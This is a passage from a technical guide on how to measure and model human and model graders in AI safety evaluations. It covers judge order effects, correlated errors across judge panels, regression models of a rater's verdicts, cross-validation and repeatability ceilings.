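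This design also makes the result less certain than it looks. The published standard errors are about what 44,550 independent labels would give, but there were only 3,000 tweets, and the 15 or so labels on each tweet are bound to be correlated. If that correlation is .3, the effective number of labels is about 8,600. The trend would then be about 2.5 standard errors from zero for offensive language and only about 1.7 for hate speech.

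A grader's labels can change more between sessions than within them. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) had two annotators mark passages from research papers as annoying or not. In one group of papers, the second annotator's rate of "annoying" labels rose from 5.6% in the first batch to 10.0% in the second, labelled on a different day. The rate was flat within each batch. Hidden repeats gave little sign of the jump, because only two of this annotator's 80 repeated labels changed to or from "annoying". A repeat study can therefore miss drift that a plot of the label rate over time would show.

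Long runs of identical labels are another warning sign. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), all three annotators produced longer runs as the work went on, and the median time per tweet fell from about 20 seconds to under 9. But runs can also lengthen because one label has become more common. If a rater's verdicts are independent, her runs of "safe" verdicts average two when half her verdicts are "safe" and more than three when 70% are. Evaluators should therefore compare the observed runs with those in randomly shuffled copies of the same batch.

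The basic check on a fitted grader model is to put its residuals in grading order, correlate each one with the one before it, and plot their average by position and by session. With 1,000 verdicts, the correlation has a standard error of about .03, so a value above about .06 or below about -.06 is worth investigating. If the grading order is random, the check works without reference labels, because unmodelled policy on one response is then unrelated to unmodelled policy on the next.

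A model judge can't carry anything over from one response to the next if it grades each in a fresh call, but it can if evaluators save money by putting 20 responses into one prompt. A provider may also change the model during the study, which would appear as a jump in the residuals.

### What randomising the order of answers achieves

When a safety evaluation asks a model judge which of two responses is safer, the order of the responses can affect the verdict. *Will the Judge Flip?* (Shaik, Villuri and Doboli, 2026) tested this with four small judges on 534 pairs of answers from JudgeBench, a general benchmark for model judges. Swapping the answers changed between 31% and 50% of the verdicts, depending on the judge. Repeating 100 of the comparisons in the original order changed no verdicts.

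The researchers then tried to predict which verdicts would change. Just before a judge gave its verdict with the answers in the first order, they recorded its activations, the numbers inside the model as it processes text. They used these to train a linear probe, which turns a weighted sum of the activations into a probability that the verdict will change. Given one comparison whose verdict changed and one whose verdict did not, the probe gave the first a higher probability between 62% and 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its predictions were more accurate than those based on a combination of the judge's stated confidence, the probabilities of the two verdicts, the lengths of the answers and the judge's first choice. The probe also worked on a second benchmark without retraining.

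So for these judges, order sensitivity is a repeatable and partly predictable property of the comparison, and randomising the order doesn't remove it. The independence comes from the coin toss that decides which answer goes first, because the toss is unrelated to the answers' features and to every other toss. With random order, a judge's preference for the first answer favours neither model on average, but individual verdicts become noisier. When swapping the answers flips the verdict, a random order gives the correct choice exactly half the time.

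Each judge needs a separate coin toss to decide which answer comes first. If nine judges see the same order and most of them favour the first answer, they will tend to make the same mistakes. Ba and colleagues fit a model with a term for such shared effects.

Judging every pair in both orders and averaging the results removes the order effect, but it doubles the number of judgements and leaves a tie wherever the verdict flips. A probe could in principle limit the second run to risky pairs, but Shaik and colleagues did not test how much this would save. The probe also needs the model's activations, which evaluators can't read in closed models.

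### Features and verdicts from the same call

If a model judge codes the features and grades the response in the same call, one mistake can affect both. For example, a judge that overlooks a warning on one run may record "no warning" and also give a higher score. The regression would then attribute the resulting correlation to the judge's consistent policy, although it came from noise.

Suppose a judge's policy ignores warnings, so the average score is 5 whether or not a response has one. Half of the responses have a warning. On 10% of runs, the judge reads the response harshly, adds two points and records no warning, regardless of the text. On another 10%, it reads the response generously, subtracts two points and records a warning, again regardless of the text. On the remaining runs, it scores 5 and correctly records whether there is a warning.

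Half of the responses are then coded "no warning", and these average 5 + .2 × 2 = 5.4 because a fifth of them come from harsh runs. The responses coded "warning" average 4.6. A regression therefore gives warnings a weight of −0.8, although the judge's policy gives them no weight. The model also appears to predict the judge's verdicts, but only because the same slips affect both the codes and the verdicts.

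Coding mistakes made in a separate call, by contrast, usually pull a feature's weight towards zero, because some responses are put in the wrong group for reasons unrelated to their scores. The model then misses some of the policy, but the mistakes don't create a weight for a feature that has none in the policy.

To measure the problem, evaluators can run the combined prompt twice on each response. They then use the features from the first run to fit two models, one to the first run's verdicts and one to the second run's. Both models contain the same coding mistakes, so if the first fits better, the difference must come from noise shared within a run. In the example, the weight of −0.8 would drop to zero in the second model.

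Making separate calls does not remove connections between ratings that are stable across calls. One example is the halo effect, in which an overall impression influences ratings of separate qualities. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured this effect in essay scoring by correlating the residuals for different traits. The average correlation for twelve model judges was .26, with a range from .15 to .49. When model judges and people scored the same traits on two sets of essays, the judges' median correlation was .19 on the first set and .37 on the second. The two human raters had correlations of .36 and .47 on the first set and .53 and .59 on the second. Asking a person to code the features and grade the response in one sitting is therefore no safer than asking a model.

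*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) used a separate call for each criterion in its main runs because of the halo effect, but separate calls can make a judge less accurate. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a benchmark, tested twelve judges on criteria including safety. Separate calls lowered accuracy by 3.0 points on a 100-point measure when the judges also had to give explanations, but by only 0.2 points when they didn't. Coding the features in separate calls without explanations therefore seems a sensible default. It also fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that judges were most repeatable when they gave no explanation.

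### Errors that graders share

Evaluators often pool several graders' verdicts by majority vote or averaging. The formula for batches applies here too, with graders in place of verdicts. If k graders' errors correlate ρ on average, then

effective number of graders = k ÷ [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

Nine judges with an error correlation of .5 are equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × .5) = 1.8 independent judges. However many judges the evaluators add, this number can't exceed 1 ÷ .5 = 2. If the correlation were .1, the same nine would be equivalent to 5 independent judges.

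"Error" here means the whole difference from the reference label, including both bias and noise. Separate calls to different judges are unlikely to share noise, but the judges can easily share a mistaken policy about a particular kind of response.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on whether one sentence supports another, contradicts it or leaves it open. The reference label for each of 1,000 items was the majority choice of 100 people. The judges' errors had an average correlation of .39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The judges' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, hardly better than the best single judge at 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the majority vote was less accurate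 than the best judge.

Changing the wording, the order of the labels or the temperature barely changed the correlation. This is expected if the judges share policies, because rerunning them averages out only noise. In about half of the wrong choices on the 51 items, the judges marked a contradiction where most people did not, which suggests that they share an overly broad idea of what counts as a contradiction. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to .46.

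More sophisticated ways of combining graders' judgements did not help much. The Dawid-Skene method, a standard one, estimates each grader's error rates from the pattern of agreement between graders. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) explains that the method assumes graders' responses are independent once the correct label is known, although extended versions allow for groups of similar graders. In Kohli's main test, Dawid-Skene was right 70.7% of the time, slightly less often than a simple majority vote.

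*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compares small open models with frontier models on datasets including PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of human preferences for safety training. Its ten "open" judges are five small models with two prompts each.

| Panel | Task | Error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine judges (Kohli) | Relations between sentences | .39 | 2.18 |
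| Ten open judges (Hossain and colleagues) | RewardBench, a general benchmark | .21 | 3.51 |
| The same ten | PKU-SafeRLHF | .27 | 2.95 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | RewardBench | .56 | 1.41 |
| The same three | PKU-SafeRLHF | .60 | 1.37 |
| Six frontier and five open judges | PKU-SafeRLHF | .25 | 3.11 |

Using frontier judges from three different companies gave little protection against shared errors. On the safety data, their majority vote matched the human preference on 68% of pairs, while the individual judges averaged 71%. The mixed panel did best at 71.3%, but with only 300 pairs these differences could be chance. Hossain and colleagues warn that the effective number describes how precisely a panel measures an average and doesn't predict how accurate its majority vote will be.

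Older studies of a wider range of models found the same pattern. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices among the wrong answers. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did accurate models from different companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, corrected for the agreement that accuracy alone produces. For example, two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. Even after this correction, more capable models made more similar mistakes.

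Errors in the reference labels can exaggerate all of these correlations. If a label is wrong, every judge who gets the case right appears to make the same mistake. Suppose three judges each err independently on 4% of cases, and another 4% of the reference labels are wrong. The judges will seem about 92% accurate, like the frontier judges on RewardBench, and their apparent errors will correlate at about .46. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly flipping up to 10% of the labels barely changed the correlation among the ten open judges. But those judges were wrong so often that a few bad labels made little difference, so the check is less reassuring for the frontier judges.

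Scores have the same problem. If the reference scores are as noisy as each judge's, the differences between judge and reference will correlate at .5 even when the judges are independent. This may explain part of the correlation of about .65 that Kim and colleagues found when models rated job applicants, since they compared the models with hand labels. Kohli's evidence is more convincing because a majority of 100 people is a much steadier reference, except where the vote was close. Evaluators can have their expert panel re-examine the cases where all the graders disagree with the reference label.

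A model judge can also share errors with the model it judges. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark 39 models' answers to hard questions without seeing the correct answers. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated less accurate models, especially those from the judge's own company. Both studies tested knowledge, but a safety judge could make a similar error if it shares the tested model's false belief that a dangerous mixture is harmless.

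When evaluators report a pooled result, they should treat each response as one observation, however many judges graded it. Hossain and colleagues give an example with ten judges and 100 pairs of responses. Counting all 1,000 votes as independent puts the difference between the two sides 2.03 standard errors from zero, which is statistically significant. Counting the 100 pairs instead puts it at 1.52, which is not significant.

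A low average correlation doesn't prove that a panel is safe. Hossain and colleagues reversed up to 20% of the reference labels, choosing pairs where a group of judges with strong order effects had picked the answer that would become wrong. The correlation between the judges' votes fell from .22 to .07, which would suggest a more independent panel, but the majority vote became less accurate. The test was artificial, so it doesn't show how often such failures occur naturally.

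Checks that use only the judges' own behaviour have a similar limit. Ba and colleagues combined uncertainty, disagreement and sensitivity to conditions into a risk score that needs no reference labels. On a large set of chatbot comparisons, the majority of 17 judges disagreed with the human preference 34% of the time. In the half with the lowest risk scores, it still disagreed 20% of the time. Some of this disagreement is probably noise in the human preferences, but judges who confidently agree on a wrong answer also get a low risk score. Evaluators can detect these shared errors only by comparing the panel's verdicts with reference labels on at least a sample of responses.

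## Fitting the model to past verdicts

Suppose a rater has labelled 800 responses, the answers of four language models to each of 200 requests, and called 240 (30%) unsafe. The evaluators want a model of her policy that can label next month's responses. They have to choose which verdicts to use, code the features, fit the weights and test the predictions on requests not used in the fitting.

### Choosing the verdicts

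The evaluators should use the rater's original verdicts. If she changed some of them after talking to colleagues, the revised record mixes her policy with theirs.

Armstrong recommends cases that cover most reasonable possibilities and whose features aren't closely correlated. In safety responses, the features often are correlated. Refusals rarely contain instructions, for example, so a regression can't easily separate the effect of the refusal on the rater's verdict from the effect of leaving out the instructions. To reduce this correlation, the evaluators can take 40 responses that give instructions and write a second version of each that opens with a refusal but keeps the instructions. Armstrong accepts constructed cases like these if they seem realistic to the person judging them.

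When unsafe verdicts are rare, evaluators may want to keep all of them and only some of the safe ones. If they keep all 240 unsafe verdicts and a random 240 of the 560 safe ones, the odds of "unsafe" in the sample are 560 ÷ 240 = 2.33 times the odds in the full set. In a logistic model, they can correct for this by subtracting the natural logarithm of 2.33, about 0.85, from the constant, and the other weights need no correction.

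### Choosing the features

Four features are a reasonable start:

| Feature | Codes | Describes |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Refusal = 1 if the response declines the request, 0 if not | The response |
| Actionable detail | 0 (no usable instructions) to 3 (complete instructions) | The response |
| Severity of possible harm | 0 (none) to 3 (deaths) | The request |
| Intent | −1 (innocent purpose given), 0 (none given), 1 (harmful purpose given) | The request |

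Severity and intent are the same for all four responses to a request, so the 800 responses give only 200 separate codings of each. If the rater also reacts to something else about a request, her reaction can affect all four verdicts.

Evaluators can find other features by asking several graders what they look at, but people don't always know what influences them. Armstrong gives the example of an interviewer who thinks she is judging a candidate's job skills but is also influenced by height, looks and accent. So tone and length are worth testing even if no grader mentions them.

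A model judge's own explanations can also suggest features to include. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) finds features in the reasons a judge gives for preferring one item to another. Its statistical model assumes that the more strongly a feature favours the winner, the more likely the judge is to cite it. Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues (2025) warn in *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* that such reasons can be persuasive without having caused the verdict. They have a language model propose considerations for and against a verdict, then keep only those that fit the words that most influenced the judge. For a question about building a weapon in Minecraft, the result might be "harmful because of the weapon request, despite the video game context". An evaluator who saw many explanations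 like this could add a feature for fictional settings.

The list of features should stay short. Armstrong writes that regression studies can seldom deal with more than five variables and that even three can be a strain. He also suggests splitting a feature when its effect isn't linear. If a rater ignores vague instructions but objects to complete ones, two yes-or-no features, "gives any instructions" and "gives complete instructions", will fit her verdicts better than one scale from 0 to 3.

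### People, rubrics and embeddings

Evaluators can have people code the features, ask a language model rubric questions, or use text embeddings. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text. Texts with similar content get similar lists.

| | Coded by people | Rubric answers from a language model | Text embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual number of features | A handful | A handful to a hundred | Hundreds or thousands |
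| Main cost | Minutes of work per response | At least one call per question | One cheap computation per response |
| Can evaluators read the weights? | Yes | Yes | No |
| What the features miss | Whatever the coding sheet omits | The same, plus whatever the model misreads | Small details with large effects, such as one wrong quantity |
| Main danger | Coders who apply the scale differently | Noisy or biased answers | Fitting noise |

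Human coding works best when the codes require little judgement. Armstrong cites Hamm's 1991 study of highway engineers, in which models built on objective measures were more accurate than models built on subjective ones. For example, counting the exact quantities in a response is more objective than rating how detailed it feels.

For rubric answers, the most informative study is *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026). It asked 21 model judges which of two responses was better overall, and which had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, harmfulness and factual accuracy. The pairs tested general quality, not safety. The study asked about each attribute in a separate call, repeated the call with the order of the responses swapped, and counted an answer only if both calls gave the same result.

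This second call increased agreement between judges. With single calls, two judges agreed about an attribute 76.5% of the time, no more often than they agreed about which response was better (76.7%), so breaking a verdict into rubric questions doesn't by itself produce more consistent data. Counting only the answers that stayed the same in both orders raised agreement on attributes to 90.7%. Under this stricter rule, however, the 19 judges in the main analysis gave usable answers to only 27% to 64% of the questions, depending on the judge.

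Among judges who preferred different responses, agreement on the usable answers was 94% for harmfulness and 91% for refusal tendency, but only 64% for factual accuracy. A language model may therefore be good at labelling compliance but poor at judging whether a set of instructions would work.

Evaluators can use one shared set of codes for all graders. Cao and colleagues predicted each judge's overall choices correctly 82.2% of the time from that judge's own attribute answers, and 82.0% of the time from the majority answers of all 19 judges. Shared codes also cost less and reduce the risk that an error in one call affects both the features and the verdict.

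The rubric should be final before anyone fits the model. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) finalizes the questions first, then fits the scoring formula to one set of human-scored texts and tests it on another. An evaluator who rewords the questions until the test result improves can no longer use that result to judge how well the model will do on new texts.

Embeddings can carry information that nobody thought to code, such as a sneering tone. If the judge is an open model, evaluators can also use its internal activations. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) trains a probe on these activations to predict human labels, and gives every method it compares the same number of labels. An evaluator comparing embeddings with rubric answers should also give both methods the same number of verdicts, because a method with more features usually gains more from extra verdicts.

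A regression with too many features can fit noise. If an analyst regresses 200 scores on 100 features that have nothing to do with them, the regression will on average explain 100 ÷ 199, or about half, of the variance purely by chance. On new responses, its predictions will be worse than guessing the average score. Richer features capture more of a grader's policy only when there are enough verdicts, or a strong enough regularization penalty, to limit this overfitting.

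### Linear, logistic or ordinal

A linear model suits scores such as 0 to 10. For labels, logistic regression predicts the log-odds of "unsafe", also called the logit. Suppose the fit to the rater's verdicts gives

logit = −4 + 1.6 × detail + 0.9 × severity − 2.5 × refusal

The probability of an "unsafe" verdict is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−logit). For example, suppose a response explains most of the steps for disabling a home alarm, and the coders give it 2 for detail, 2 for severity and 0 for refusal. Its logit is −4 + 3.2 + 1.8 − 0 = 1, so the probability is .73.

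Each extra point of detail multiplies the odds by e^1.6, or about 5. With complete instructions (detail 3) the probability would be .93, and with sparse ones (detail 1) it would be .35. If the response opened with a refusal but kept the same instructions, the probability would be .18. That last prediction is worth checking, because it means the rater usually accepts dangerous instructions if a refusal comes first. It may be an artefact, since almost no refusals in the record contained instructions.

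An ordinal model handles a few ordered categories without assuming equal steps between them. It uses one weighted sum and a separate constant for each boundary between categories. If the rater could also choose "borderline", the constant might be −4 for "unsafe" and −2.5 for "borderline or worse". The alarm response would then have a .73 chance of being rated "unsafe" and a .92 chance of being rated "borderline or worse", which leaves .19 for "borderline" and .08 for "safe".

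The choice between these forms usually matters less than the choice of features. Armstrong, generalising from research on econometric models, writes that the type of regression does not much affect how accurately a model predicts an expert's judgements.

### Penalising large weights

Ordinary logistic regression picks the weights that make the recorded verdicts most probable. It does this by minimising the log loss, which is the sum of −ln(p) over all verdicts, where p is the probability the model gave the recorded verdict. If the model gives a probability of .73 that the rater will call the alarm response unsafe, a verdict of "unsafe" adds −ln(.73) = 0.31 to the sum, and a verdict of "safe" adds −ln(.27) = 1.31.

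This can produce absurd weights. If the rater called every single refusal safe, a refusal weight of −5 fits better than −2.5, −10 fits better still, and the best weight is minus infinity. A penalty prevents this. The analyst minimises

log loss + λ × (sum of the squared weights)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. A larger weight now has to improve the fit by enough to pay for itself. The constant is normally exempt, because penalising it would pull the predicted share of unsafe responses towards one half.

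Before fitting, the analyst should rescale the features to the same spread. A feature with a small range needs a large weight to have any effect, so the penalty would otherwise penalise it more just because of its scale. To choose λ, the analyst can try several values and keep the one that gives the best predictions of verdicts left out of the fit. Cao and colleagues used this type of penalty with a fixed strength for all their judges. Penalising the absolute sizes of the weights instead sets some weights to exactly zero, which drops those features from the model.

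### How many verdicts are enough

Dawes offers a rule of thumb, based on computer simulations, that regression weights need 15 to 20 cases per feature before they predict new cases better than equal weights do. A model with four features would therefore need 60 to 80 verdicts, and one using an embedding of 768 numbers would need about 11,500 to 15,400. Dawes notes that the exact ratio depends on how well the features predict the outcome and how they correlate with one another.

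When the verdicts are labels, evaluators would be prudent to count only the rarer label. If 10% of verdicts are "unsafe", they need 600 to 800 verdicts to collect 60 to 80 unsafe ones. For severity and intent, they should count requests instead of responses. Armstrong estimates that more than 100 real cases are needed, or at least 20 constructed ones with uncorrelated features, though he calls these figures rough.

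A penalty on the weights reduces the number of labels needed. In a separate experiment, Cao and colleagues fitted weights for all 87 attributes to reference labels. On the three datasets where they varied the number of labels, accuracy improved little beyond 128 to 256 labels, or at most three per attribute. They were predicting reference labels, so this is only a rough guide to how many verdicts are needed to predict a grader.

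When there are too few verdicts even for that, equal weights are a good fallback. The analyst decides from general knowledge whether each feature should raise or lower the score, standardises each feature by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, then adds or subtracts the results accordingly. Dawes calls equal weighting without standardisation nonsensical, because a feature with a wide range would dominate the total.

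For the alarm response, suppose the means are 1.2 for detail, 1.5 for severity and .4 for refusal, with standard deviations of 1, 1 and .49. The score is

(2 − 1.2) ÷ 1 + (2 − 1.5) ÷ 1 − (0 − .4) ÷ .49 = 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.8 = 2.1

The rater judged 30% of responses "unsafe", so the evaluators can set the cut-off at the score that 30% of responses exceed. Even a small sample estimates the rater's share tolerably well, because it is a single number.

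Armstrong describes Simester and Brodie's model of how 38 New Zealand judges sentenced sex offenders. It used 23 features but only 67 offenders, about three per feature. When tested on 22 of these offenders, the model was about as accurate as the fallback of equal weights.

Equal weights can also settle a dispute about how much each factor matters. In the 1970s, Denver's police and their critics disagreed about a new type of bullet. Dawes recounts how Hammond and Adelman asked policymakers which properties mattered and had ballistics experts rate each bullet on them. The policymakers could not agree on the weights, so Hammond and Adelman made them equal. The bullet with the highest score was better than the existing one at stopping an attacker and less likely to injure, and the city council accepted it. Safety evaluators can divide the work similarly, with chemists coding whether instructions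 would work and a policy team deciding how much that should count.

### Testing on held-out requests

The evaluators should hold out whole requests. If they divide the 800 responses at random, most held-out responses will answer a request that also appears in the fitting set. A model with many features can then score well by identifying the request, even without embeddings, because responses to the same request share the same severity and intent codes.

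In five-fold cross-validation, the analyst divides the 200 requests into five groups of 40, fits the model on four groups and predicts the fifth, then repeats this until every group has been predicted. This gives each of the 800 verdicts a prediction from a model fitted without any verdicts on that request. If the analyst also uses these predictions to choose λ or the features, the model will look slightly better than it is, so it is worth keeping a separate group of requests for a final test.

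A match rate is hard to interpret without a baseline, since predicting "safe" for every response would match this rater 70% of the time. The predicted probabilities should also match how often the rater gives each verdict. Among held-out responses with a predicted probability of "unsafe" near .73, about 73% should have "unsafe" verdicts. If only 55% do, the model is overconfident, usually because the penalty is too weak.

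### Reading the weights

Fitted weights are less stable than the predictions made from them. Cao and colleagues split their data in half and fitted each judge's weights separately on each half. On the full collection of 50,013 pairs, the corrected correlations between the two sets of weights were between .91 and .99. When they fitted each of the 17 source datasets separately, the correlations ranged from .19 to .78. Some of the datasets with less reproducible weights had 4,000 pairs, or about 46 per attribute, which is well above Dawes's ratio.

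The two findings are compatible because Dawes's rule is about predictions. Several of the 87 attributes overlap, such as verbosity, elaboration and level of detail. A model fitted to one half of the data may put the weight on verbosity, and a model fitted to the other half may put it on elaboration, but the two will still make similar predictions. An evaluator should therefore be cautious about concluding from one fit that a grader's verdicts depend on elaboration.

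Armstrong advises dropping a feature if its weight has the opposite sign to what the expert believes. This makes sense for a forecaster whose goal is accuracy, but for someone studying a grader, a weight with an unexpected sign may be the most interesting result. Suppose warnings seem to raise the chance of an "unsafe" verdict. This could be because dangerous responses carry more warnings, or because the rater takes a warning as proof that the model knew it should not have answered. The evaluators can find out by removing the warnings from 50 responses and having the rater judge both versions in separate sessions.

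Comparing the model's weights with those of a model fitted to the reference labels can expose a bias. Armstrong reports a study in which 15 psychiatrists predicted which of 40 patients would become violent. Their predictions correlated .49 with the patients' suspiciousness, but suspiciousness had practically no correlation (−.03) with actual assaults.

### Examining a contrary verdict

Suppose the rater labelled the alarm response "safe", although the model gives "unsafe" a probability of .73. One such verdict is unsurprising, because the model predicts about 27 "safe" verdicts among 100 responses with the same codes.

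The verdict could be noise, the coders could have made a mistake, or the rater could be reacting to something missing from the model. The coding is the easiest to check. If the instructions skip an essential step, detail should have been coded 1, which lowers the probability to .35 and makes "safe" the expected verdict.

If the codes are right, the evaluators should look at what the model omits. In this case the user wrote that he was standing outside his own house with the alarm ringing, but the fitted model has no term for intent. If the evaluators added one and its fitted weight were 1.8, with the other weights unchanged, the innocent purpose would lower the logit from 1 to −0.8 and the probability to .31.

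Repeated judgements help show whether a verdict that contradicts the prediction is noise or part of the grader's policy. With a model judge, ten new runs are enough for a single case. Suppose the predicted chance of "unsafe" is .73 but eight of the ten runs say "safe". The prediction is almost certainly wrong for this response, because if it were right, eight or more "safe" verdicts would occur less than once in a thousand sets of ten. A human rater can't judge one response ten times, so the evaluators might instead ask her to rejudge 40 responses that she called "safe" despite predictions near .73. If all 40 verdicts were noise, about 29 should change to "unsafe". If only five do, the rater has a stable reason that the features don't record.

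A predicted probability of .73 could therefore mean either that the rater wavers on every such response or that she is perfectly consistent and always approves of the same 27% of them. The model's predictions are the same in both cases, so we can tell which is true only from repeated verdicts on the same responses.

### The repeatability ceiling

Even a perfect model of a grader's policy can't predict the noise in her verdicts. Suppose the rater's repeated verdicts agree 90% of the time. If every response has the same flip rate, the formula for repeat studies gives a flip rate of about 5%, so a model that always predicted her usual verdict would match her single verdicts about 95% of the time. If the fitted model matches only 85% of her verdicts on held-out requests, it is missing some of her policy.

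One can also estimate how much it misses. Let q be the share of responses on which the model predicts her usual verdict, and e the flip rate. The model matches a single verdict when it predicts the usual one and she doesn't flip, or when it predicts the unusual one and she does:

match rate = q(1 − e) + (1 − q)e

With a match rate of .85 and e = .053, q is about .89, so the model is wrong about her policy on roughly 11% of responses. This assumes that she is no more likely to flip on the responses the model gets wrong, which is optimistic, since her flips and the model's errors both tend to occur near the cut-off.

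Flip rates usually differ between cases, and this lowers the ceiling. With the same 90% agreement, her average flip rate could be as high as 10%, and a perfect model would then match 90% of single verdicts. So the ceiling is between 90% and 95%, and 85% is too low even if the ceiling is 90%.

The lower limit holds for any grader, because predicting the usual verdict works at least as well as using one verdict to predict another. If a grader calls a response unsafe 80% of the time, the prediction "unsafe" matches 80% of verdicts, while two of the grader's own verdicts match .8² + .2² = 68% of the time. A fitted model that matches the grader less often than the grader's repeated verdicts match each other must therefore be missing some of the grader's policy. A model that does slightly better than the repeated verdicts may still be missing some.

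Sampling error can make the comparison inconclusive. With 200 held-out verdicts, a match rate of 85% has a 95% confidence interval from about 80% to 90%, which reaches the bottom of the ceiling's range. Using all 800 verdicts through cross-validation narrows the interval to about 82% to 88%, or slightly wider because responses to the same request are related. The repeat study also has a margin of error.

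If a model scores well above the ceiling, information has probably leaked, usually because the same requests appear in both the fitting and test sets or because some features came from the same call as the verdict.

When a model falls short, the evaluators can fit a more flexible one, perhaps on embeddings, to the same verdicts. If the flexible model reaches 91% on held-out requests and the model with four features reaches 85%, the missing policy depends on something in the text that the features don't capture. If both stay at 85%, either the policy depends on something neither model can represent, or there are too few verdicts to learn it.

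A match rate is hard to interpret without repeated judgements. Cao and colleagues collected each overall choice only once, so nobody can tell how much of the 18% of choices their models failed to predict was noise. For scores, the same test compares the share of variance the model explains on held-out requests with the grader's repeatability.

### Models for several graders

With several graders, the simplest approach is to give each a separate model. This wastes data when graders have much in common. A joint model estimates shared weights and lets each grader depart from them:

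logit for grader j = aⱼ + (w₁ + d₁ⱼ) × detail + (w₂ + d₂ⱼ) × severity + (w₃ + d₃ⱼ) × refusal

The term aⱼ is the grader's overall severity, or how readily that grader says "unsafe" regardless of the case. It is separate from the feature called severity, which describes the possible harm. The weights w are common to all graders, and each d is one grader's departure from a common weight. Penalising the departures keeps the weights for a grader with 30 verdicts close to the common weights, while allowing those for a grader with 1,000 verdicts to differ where the verdicts support it.

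Three invented raters show why the model needs both kinds of term. The first uses the weights already given, the second is harsher in every case, and the third gives less weight to detail and more to possible harm.

| Rater | Constant | Weight on detail | Weight on severity | Alarm response (detail 2, severity 2) | Full instructions for a harmless prank (detail 3, severity 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
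| First | −4 | 1.6 | 0.9 | .73 | .69 |
| Second | −3 | 1.6 | 0.9 | .88 | .86 |
| Third | −4 | 0.6 | 1.9 | .73 | .10 |

A model with only a severity term for each rater could describe the first two raters but not the third, who agrees with the first about the alarm but disagrees completely about the prank. All the raters should label some of the same responses. Otherwise, a rater who happened to receive worse responses may look harsh, unless the features fully account for the difference.

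Cao and colleagues' results favour grader-specific weights. Even when every judge's model used the same majority answers about the attributes, the judges' fitted weights correlated only .58 with one another on average, which is lower than the split-half figures suggest estimation error alone would produce. *LLM-Rubric* (2025) found that human graders also differed greatly in how they used a four-point satisfaction scale. To predict a particular person's ratings, it feeds a language model's answers to rubric questions into a small network that adjusts the result to match that person.

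#### Methods that use no features

The Dawid-Skene method needs no features. It assumes that each response has one hidden correct label and that each grader has two error rates, one for safe responses and one for unsafe ones. It first guesses the labels, for example by majority vote, and uses them to estimate each grader's error rates. It then recalculates the labels, giving more weight to graders with low error rates, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

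Suppose the model estimates that half of all responses are unsafe, and that one grader is right 90% of the time and two others 60% of the time, whether the response is safe or unsafe. The first grader says "unsafe" and the other two say "safe". If the response is unsafe, the chance of these verdicts is .9 × .4 × .4 = .144. If it is safe, the chance is .1 × .6 × .6 = .036. The probability that the response is unsafe is therefore .144 ÷ (.144 + .036) = .80, although the majority said "safe". Multiplying the chances is valid only if the graders' errors are independent.

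Recent models of judge panels replace the hidden label with a hidden quantity on a continuous scale. The model by Ba and colleagues gives each comparison a shared preference, multiplies it by a discrimination term for each judge, and then adds the judge's own leaning. A judge with high discrimination responds strongly to the panel's shared preference. Penalties pull the discrimination terms towards one and the leanings towards zero. To check a judge against the panel, Ba and colleagues estimate the shared preference from the other judges' answers alone, so that the judge's own answer can't inflate its agreement with the panel. Their method needs the probabilities that a judge assigns to each verdict, which some providers don't reveal.

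Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, use a similar term to rank language models. The probability that judge k prefers model A to model B is

1 ÷ (1 + e^−γₖ(s_A − s_B))

where s is a model's quality score and γₖ is the judge's discrimination. If A scores one point higher than B, a judge with γ = 2 prefers A 88% of the time and a judge with γ = 0.2 only 55% of the time. In their simulations, a model that treated all judges as equal gave confidence intervals that missed the true scores more and more often as the number of comparisons grew. The extra data narrowed the intervals around a biased estimate.

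| Method | Estimates for each grader | Estimates for each case | Can it predict verdicts on a response nobody has graded? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features with terms for each grader | Severity and weights | Nothing beyond the coded features | Yes |
| Dawid-Skene | Error rates | Probability of each label | No |
| Ba and colleagues | Leaning, discrimination and reaction to conditions such as answer order | Shared preference | No |
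| Xu and colleagues | Discrimination | Nothing, but a quality score for each language model | Only as a comparison between two models it has ranked |

The three methods without features can represent anything the graders have in common, including reactions that nobody knows how to code as features. But they estimate a consensus, so if most of a panel shares a mistaken policy, the mistaken judges will look discriminating and the one correct judge will look unreliable. The feature model predicts only what each grader would say, not who is right.

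### One grader, a group or the average

Modelling a single grader makes sense when that grader's standard is the one that should apply, as with a toxicologist who has the final say on chemical requests. It also suits an evaluation in which one model judge labels everything and the evaluators want to know what its verdicts depend on. Armstrong recommends picking the most successful expert, but this requires reference labels.

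A joint model is better when many raters have each labelled a modest number of responses, or when the panel's members change from month to month. It lets the evaluators predict how the same panel would have labelled every response. Otherwise, the share of responses labelled unsafe might rise only because a harsh rater joined.

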